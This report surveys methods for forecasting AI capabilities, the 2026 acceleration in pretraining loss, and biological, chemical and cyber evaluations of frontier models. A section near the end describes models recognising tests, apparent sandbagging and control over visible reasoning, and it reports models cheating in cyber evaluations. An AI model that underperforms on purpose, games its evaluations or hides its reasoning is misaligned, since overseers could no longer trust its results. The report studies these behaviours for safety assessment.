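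*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) explains how Meta used this procedure for a set of science questions before training its largest Llama 3 model. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to predict the scores of two open models on eight tasks, with small models that together took about 1% of the target models' compute. The third step is the weakest, because if every small model scores at chance, the accuracies lie on the flat part of the S and give little indication of where the curve will turn upward. Meta worked around this by adding older, larger models to the second fit.

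OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success at programming problems more directly, by fitting a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and problems like those would matter most to a forecaster of misuse.

Outsiders can't usually train a series of models, but they can study existing ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. It reduced the scores to a few underlying abilities through principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. Within each family of models, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The paper then fitted an S-shaped curve from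 the abilities to the skill of interest, using weaker models, and used the curve to predict the skill of stronger ones. This method correctly predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act as an agent. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) measured the errors of a simpler version based on compute.

Fine-tuning can reveal a skill before it would normally appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models further training on examples of a task. This training makes the skill appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would, and more examples lower that scale further. The researchers varied the number of examples, fitted a curve to the scale at which the skill appeared, and extended the curve to almost no examples to predict when an ordinary model should acquire the skill. The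 method is difficult to apply to misuse because it requires worked examples of the dangerous task, and a set good enough to give a reliable forecast would itself be hazardous.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) dealt with a different kind of surprise in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a model with a few thousand requests and then release it to users who make billions. An output too rare to show up in the test could then appear many times. Their method has four steps:

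1. Choose a sample of requests and a harmful kind of output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Estimate, for each request, the probability that the model produces that output, even if the probability is minute.
3. Take the highest of these probabilities and fit how the maximum grows as the sample gets larger.
4. Extend the fit to the number of requests expected after release.

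The method uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method forecasts what an existing model will do at large scale, not what skills the next model will have.

| Method | Range of the forecast | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, two stages (Llama 3) | About 10,000 times more compute | Slight underestimate on one set of science questions |
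| Small models, two stages (Bhagia and colleagues) | About 100 times the compute of all the small models together | Within 2 percentage points on four tasks; 6.9 points on average on four others |
| Small models, direct fit (GPT-4) | 1,000 times more compute | Close for most groups of programming problems; GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest |
| Many public models (Owen) | 10 times more compute | 6 percentage points for an average over many tasks; 18 points for a single task |
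| Repeated attempts (Hu and colleagues) | One model of 2.4 billion parameters | 0.05% on programming problems |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Up to 4 times more compute | Accurate in some of the cases tested |
| Extreme values (Jones and colleagues) | Up to 1,000 times more requests | Within a factor of ten in 86% of forecasts of the worst request |

The longest ranges come from tasks on which the small models had some measurable success. Fine-tuning addresses the harder case, in which they have none, but its range is only a factor of four. Averages over many tasks are fairly predictable because errors on individual tasks cancel out. A capability threshold is harder to predict because it concerns a narrow set of skills, for which Owen's error was three times as large.

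### How the forecasts have held up

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that only 39% of the tasks followed a simple, predictable trend as loss fell. On others, scores jumped, fluctuated or got worse. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could also change the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It found that, for models of up to 17 billion parameters, a power law related compute directly to accuracy on several popular tests and extrapolated better than the two-stage method.

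The studies differ partly because Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, including the ratio of data to parameters. A developer can do this within one series of models, but normally changes the recipe for the next generation. Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times the compute. A forecast based on small models would underestimate the large model if it assumed the gain stayed at 1.1 times.

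Many forecasters leave compute out and extrapolate from release dates. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They chose one that uses a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons, then uses that rating to predict its score on a test. It predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a good result for a forecast made about a year ahead, although the test was one of the most closely watched in the field and had a long record of scores to fit.

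Extrapolation over time works only while the pace of progress is steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that assumption by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of ability, then checking how well each predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. But several other curves did nearly as well on any single measure, and curves that fit past data about equally well can give very different forecasts for the next year. Epoch AI concluded that the data could not settle the rate of growth.

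Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which lets developers train models by trial and error. The same is true of much cyber work. Advice on laboratory technique is harder to check, so faster progress on these measures is weaker evidence about biological misuse than about cyber misuse.

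### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its own loss record. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress and base safety standards on it. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 produced groundbreaking mathematics.

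These differences in loss look small when converted to probabilities. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, on a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of around 50%.

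These levels resemble Du and colleagues' finding that skills appear below a certain loss, and they share its limitation, since OpenAI matched abilities to losses after observing both. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The expectation for 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast, but it doesn't specify the abilities, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

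METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper plots the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because the second line is based on less than a year of models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on the fit.

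There are also doubts about the measurement itself. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the set of test code is small, and that OpenAI's method of dividing text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons across that change. The token change came long before the 2026 break, so it can't easily explain the break. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, but the blog considers this unlikely.

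If the acceleration is real, whether it lasts depends on its cause. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in a few months. Such a catch-up would end when the backlog ran out. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks that a burst of discoveries about how to train models could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, as Lorica (2026) describes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two explanations fit the existing data points about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Other companies' records could help show which is right. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

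### What loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training. But he notes that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

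Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A forecaster who watched only loss would have concluded that OpenAI's models had hardly improved between 2023 and late 2025.

In a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of the gap for open-weight models. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted the reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to loss and release date. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared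 with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

Loss can also depart from its trend while measured capabilities do not. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in two broad capability indices to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a preliminary note, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason through a problem, and that gains in this ability can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. If those gains slowed just as progress in pretraining sped up, the indices could have stayed on their old trend. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it as a hypothesis after seeing the discrepancy.

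Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that, for a common type of language model, perplexity can be an unsuitable measure for choosing between models. A lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers on the task that matters.

### Extrapolating after a change of pace

A break in the trend can change a forecast more than any ordinary error in fitting. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities in a range that starts at a loss of 0.70. Reaching that from 0.76 would take about two years and nine months at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but under five months at the pace that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026. If the pace had risen by a factor of four instead of seven, it would take about eight months, and with a factor of ten, little more than three. A careful forecast made in January 2026 from four years of data would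 have been wrong by years, and nothing in those data would have revealed the error.

Forecasters also have to decide how many separate speed-ups they have seen. Epoch AI found that progress on its capability index sped up by 90% around April 2024, while growth in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete sped up by 40% around October 2024. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the April 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had a similar, roughly twofold speed-up in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the whole industry's pace doubled twice and project a third doubling.

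The pace also determines how much notice a safety margin gives. Suppose a developer can predict a skill a fourfold increase in compute ahead, the best range that Snell and colleagues achieved. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the developer has a year to prepare safeguards. If better methods also make each calculation four times as productive every year, the notice falls to six months. By the same arithmetic, the sixfold margin that Anthropic dropped in 2024 would give about fifteen months' notice in the first case and under eight in the second. Developers can partly protect themselves by testing a model after each fixed increase in effective compute instead of at fixed dates. But if a safeguard takes a year to build, more frequent tests will not make it ready in time.

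## Biological and chemical tests of the model

Forecasts based on scaling are too imprecise for a developer to know whether its next model will cross a capability threshold, so the developer has to test the model once it exists. In biology and chemistry, the decisive test would be to let novices try to make a weapon with the model's help. Nobody will do that, so developers test for abilities that such a project would need. The best models now pass most of these tests, and judgements about the higher thresholds depend largely on small groups of experts.

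### Ruling out a threshold

A rule-out test measures an ability that a dangerous model would need. Someone trying to make a virus will run into failed experiments, so a model that cannot diagnose them cannot help a novice very much. A model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because the project also requires materials, equipment and manual skill, and being good at diagnosis may not make up for a lack of these.

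How much a test result should change a developer's belief that its model is dangerous depends on how often dangerous models pass the test and how often harmless ones do. Suppose the developer thinks, before testing, that its model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to three sets of invented pass rates.

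| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 95% | 40% | 3% | 50% |
| Weak elicitation | 50% | 20% | 21% | 52% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 8% | 31% |

When the test is well run, a fail lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to 3%. With weak elicitation, half of the dangerous models also fail, so a fail is much less reassuring. A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it. A fail would still be informative, but it is rare, and a pass barely changes the estimate, so the developer can say only that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

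In 2025, Anthropic ran tests on Claude Opus 4 that included virology tasks, trials with people and expert probing. It could not rule out that the model gave the degree of help with weapons that its policy then called ASL-3, and it released the model with the matching safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold, and described the decision as a precaution.

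A finding of "we cannot rule it out" therefore depends on the tests as much as on the model. It can apply to a model that is just good enough to pass an easy test or to one that could take a novice through a whole project. A forecaster who counts both as having crossed the threshold will date the crossing too early if the model that passed the easy test was harmless.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

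The Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known biological test, shows how quickly a model's score can become too high to be reassuring. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical work in a virology laboratory, and many include an image, such as a photograph of an experiment that has gone wrong. The questions draw on know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down.

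To get a question right, a person or model has to pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. Even with internet access, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

Scores have risen more slowly since. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5. The company had just updated its version of the test so that newer models could reason before answering. On the old version, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 had scored 56%, so the update reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, and they aren't good evidence of a trend.

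A score of 58% leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the test can still help rank models. But Anthropic's bar for a "notable" result is the experts' average, and o3 scored about twice that in 2025, so by then the test could no longer be used to rule out dangerous capabilities.

Each question presents a problem that somebody has already noticed, photographed and described. A novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem first, and then carry out the remedy by hand. The results therefore don't show that these models are better virologists than the experts.

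### The automated tests of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 is a good case because it sets out its bars in advance and explains how Anthropic weighed the results. Three groups of automated tests concern CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and two concern CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The table summarises what Anthropic reported.

| Test | Threshold | Task | Preset bar | Result |
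|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology (two tasks) | CB-1 | Plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | Answer practical questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA screening | CB-1 | Design DNA that would pass a supplier's safety screening and still work | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, with at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |
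| RNA design | CB-2 | Work out what makes unfamiliar sequences score well, then design better ones | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants; a higher bar at the best participant | Passed the first bar |
| Virus shells | CB-2 | Predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a standard protein-prediction model | Passed |

Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied both of the CB-2 tests. For the RNA design test, it had results from 57 people at the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours to study a set of scored sequences, without knowing what the scores measured. They then predicted the scores of other sequences and designed new ones. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its predictions were better on average than those of 90% of the participants, and one attempt beat the best participant.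 The data were unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

Mythos 5.1 therefore met a preset threshold in every group except DNA screening, the test Anthropic trusts least and intends to drop. The test's automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus. So the only automated result that might have been reassuring may be weak evidence about real viruses.

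Passing both CB-2 tests doesn't mean the model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic describes each test as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". Designing sequences is one early step in many projects, and the harmless virus in the shell test is useful mainly for delivering gene therapy. But since the model passed, evidence that it is below the threshold had to come from people rather than from these tests.

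### Expert red teaming

In red teaming, testers act as attackers to find out what a model would do for them. Anthropic's panel included specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence. They developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated the result on two scales. The uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for the kind of rare insights a world-leading expert could offer. The feasibility scale runs from 0, for fundamental errors in several steps, to 3, for a plan a motivated expert could carry out without major changes.

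The biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model equal to it or worse. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The experts considered most of the scenarios largely feasible. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet given a model a 4.

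The high feasibility ratings are consistent with the middling uplift ratings because experts guided the work, and a plan can be feasible mainly because of what its human author knew. Anthropic also tried the exercise for the first time with its own STEM fellows, who were not weapons specialists. The model contributed a good deal to their designs, but the raters found the plans only marginally feasible, with serious gaps in laboratory procedure and logistics. The fellows said they needed their scientific training to ask questions that produced useful answers.

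Testers' notes help explain the difference. The model began with optimistic plans and told users that real obstacles were not a problem, but readily revised a plan if a user objected. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. Users who knew enough caught these errors, while others built on them. This is a serious limitation for CB-1 as well as CB-2, since novices are the least able to object.

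### The tabletop exercise

The result that comes closest to suggesting CB-2 is from an exercise with a beneficial aim, run by Frontier Design Group. The group paired each of five biologists (two plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists) with a person skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Independent experts graded the plans.

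The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from them. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The specialists were still modestly better at noticing technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not pointed out.

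Five teams are too few to establish that the gap has closed. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten. An exercise this small was unlikely to detect a real advantage, so not finding a clear one is weak evidence that none exists. The specialists also used the model, so the exercise compares two kinds of biologist who both had help. Measuring how much the model helped would require a control group that worked without it.

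These specialists are also less expert than the world-leading ones CB-2 describes, so a general microbiologist who matches a plant pathologist may not match the best in the world.

### From the results to CB-1 but not CB-2

The two determinations rest on different kinds of reasoning. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It had already treated earlier models as CB-1 to be cautious, and it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way because of the automated results and because the model is generally more capable than they are. Anthropic states in the report's summary that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed discussion it says only that the model "may cross" the threshold. The second wording is more accurate for a forecaster, because nobody observed Mythos 5.1 or the models before it guide a novice all the way to a weapon.

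For CB-2, Anthropic argued from weaknesses. It listed four that it considered disqualifying:

- The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and it tended to arrive at the same design however the testers prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem, so a weak question got a weak answer, and it overlooked how errors accumulate over a long project.
- It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what the cited work had found.
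- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and made plans that ignored stated limits on staff or laboratory space.

Better prompts and software reduced these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. A well-resourced team would still need someone who could judge the model's suggestions, and that person is the scarce expert whom a CB-2 model would replace. This argument is reasonable, but it excludes the threshold only if each weakness is serious enough to block a project and no user can work around it. A failed rule-out test would not depend on those assumptions, provided it was a sound test of a necessary ability.

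Anthropic seems to have been aware of this. It decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 but still restricted access to some advanced biology, as it had with Mythos 5.

### Determinations since September

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about later models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 as a CB-1 model and found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the disqualifying weaknesses. In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and quoted the results of a larger tabletop exercise, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios.

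Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, the model cut the time needed roughly sevenfold by that estimate. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team with expertise in its subject, viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic again described failures of judgement, such as citing work that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations.

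The time saved nearly doubled between the two models, but feasibility, the weakness that kept them below CB-2, showed no clear improvement. A forecaster who extrapolated only the time saved would expect a model to reach CB-2 soon. Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's decision, and he doubts that the method will detect a decisive improvement in advance. The models have passed nearly all the preset bars on the automated tests, and Anthropic has not said what rating or tabletop score would put a model over CB-2. Forecasting when Anthropic will declare a model CB-2 therefore partly means predicting how a few people at the company will weigh mixed evidence.

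SecureBio independently assessed OpenAI's current model and had access to a version without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

OpenAI has also begun to test more directly for the creativity that Anthropic's experts found lacking. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new exploratory tests. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test the model's estimates of the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology and is graded separately on their accuracy and novelty. The third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone,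 using harmless organisms.

These tests could eventually replace some expert judgement with scores that outsiders can track, but they are currently small or very different from the real task. In a test with 21 experiments, a model that is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere between 50% and 90%. A simulated laboratory leaves out contaminated samples, faulty equipment and other problems that make real laboratory work difficult.

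### How much the evidence can bear

Current models probably fall short of CB-2, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Three chemists whose ratings range from 0 to about 3 are too few to give a stable estimate. The absence of any 4 doesn't prove much either. If one in five suitable experts would give a model the top rating, a panel of three would include none of them about half the time, and a panel of eight would include none about one time in six. The spread in ratings may also reflect the testers' skill with the model. Anthropic notes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for researchers with a lot of practice.

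Outside reviewers who read the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably had not crossed CB-2, but thought the determination relied too heavily on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They were also concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release, though it had arranged one for other risks. Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise and Dyno graded the RNA designs, but nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked how the company got from those results to its determination. The reviewers suggested giving a third party the unpublished data and letting it publish its own conclusion.

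#### Refusals and effort

Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for the red teaming and several of the CB-1 scores, because the ordinary version tended to refuse. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or did poorly on harmful tasks, and it may have had worse judgement than the released model. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses behind its CB-2 conclusion were more pronounced in that version. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept the conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

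SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how easily refusals can distort comparisons between models. With the separate classifiers switched off, earlier OpenAI models still refused many requests in a test about DNA screening, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. Someone comparing raw scores might have mistaken fewer refusals for a sudden gain in ability. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout.

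The RNA test may also have underestimated Mythos 5.1 because it limited the model to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public price. The outside reviewers estimated that the human participants, who command high hourly pay, had two to ten times the resources. Anthropic's own results suggest that the limits mattered, because the model improved on every measure in a second version of the test, where it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. The time, tokens and reports all changed together, so it is unclear which of them helped, but a serious attacker could provide all three.

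Tests can also overestimate how useful a model is in real research, which is messier than the cleanly presented problems that developers choose to bring out particular abilities. Anthropic also worries that short tests may underestimate a model by missing general improvements that make a whole research project more productive. These overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out in any predictable way.

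#### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests assume that the model does its best. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently, and it might deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a 2026 post on an earlier model, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it did not say so. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, says that in about 29% of transcripts from an audit of its behaviour, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. It also mentions one case of apparent sandbagging.

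A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, and most of this evidence comes from tests of behaviour rather than biology. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limits of its analysis of misaligned models, that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

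Sandbagging cannot explain a pass, so it casts no doubt on treating these models as CB-1. It could weaken the case against CB-2, however, because that case rests on what the model did badly. A model that held back its best ideas would look much like one with weak ideas, since both would converge on the same familiar design whatever the prompt.

One way developers can check for selective underperformance is to compare a model's performance on dangerous problems with its performance on harmless ones that need the same skills. A model that is holding back should do noticeably better on the harmless ones. In the crop-protection exercise, the model had little reason to refuse or hold back because the task was beneficial, but participants still found it short of original ideas and prone to missing details. This makes a lack of ability more likely than selective underperformance as the explanation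 for Mythos 5.1, though a comparison with five teams can't rule out the latter.

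## Trends in cyber capability

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two cyber thresholds. That decision makes it possible to check earlier work on cyber trends, whereas no developer has yet decided that a model has reached the higher biological thresholds. Before the decision, several groups had measured how fast models' hacking ability was growing. They were right that progress was fast and speeding up, but new models soon beat the published trends, and none of the trends indicated when a model would reach Critical.

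### Measuring a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks time horizons for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, describes the method:

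1. Collect self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system.
2. Give each task a human completion time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
3. Run a model on the tasks and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the success rate to the human completion time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve passes a chosen reliability, such as 80%.
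6. Repeat this for the best model at each date, and fit an exponential curve to the results to get a doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step usually has a form like this:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *t*₅₀)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human completion time, *t*₅₀ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes half of all four-hour tasks would complete 80% of one-hour tasks. The choice of reliability level therefore greatly affects the horizon, but it need not affect the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability.

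Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This figure is an average and applies only to tasks like those in AISI's test. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

### Two revisions in six months

By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from eight months to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

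When AISI left any single model out of the February estimate, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single odd result distorted the past trend, but it could not show whether the next models would follow that trend.

Other groups found similar rates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested models on hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. For software engineering, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. Hacking ability may largely be a by-product of general gains in programming, reasoning and working independently. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI warned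 in its evaluation of GPT-5.5 that further gains could follow quickly if this is the case. OpenAI made its first finding about Astra roughly three months later.

AISI couldn't tell whether the two new models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI couldn't estimate how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. Some successes may also overstate ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

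### An extrapolation with both doubling times

A forecaster could have used either of AISI's doubling times to predict the best model of April 2026. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, the calculation is:

horizon = 16 minutes × 2^(months since Sonnet 4.5 / doubling time)

For comparison, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from about July 2026, estimated the horizon of the best models at roughly two hours. Its cyber data ended with models from April, so the table dates the two-hour model to April 7, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners, 6.2 months after Sonnet 4.5.

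| Doubling time | Predicted horizon for April 2026 | Error | Predicted date for two hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 27 minutes | 4.4 times too short | September 2027 | 17 months late |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 40 minutes | 3.0 times too short | November 2026 | 7 months late |

The February estimate was more accurate, but it still predicted a horizon only a third as long as the real one. The improvement looks larger when measured by date, because that error fell by more than half, and the date matters more to someone who has to prepare safeguards. A doubling time of about 2.1 months would have predicted the horizon correctly, but this figure comes from only two data points, so it would be a poor basis for a new forecast.

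AISI may also have used slightly different statistical methods for the two horizons, and the starting value has some error. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole miss. For the forecasts to have been right, Sonnet 4.5's true horizon would have had to be 48 minutes with the shorter doubling time, or 70 minutes with the longer one, instead of 16.

### How the token budget changes the trend

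Both forecasts apply to models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI set this limit to compare models over time, but a real attacker could use more tokens. With 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14 hours.

The token limit also makes progress look slower. The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person takes to complete it. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. The limit therefore mattered little while models could manage only short tasks, but it began to cut off their attempts once they could manage long ones. Earlier models also gained little from larger budgets because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI has found that since November 2025 the best models can productively use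 budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

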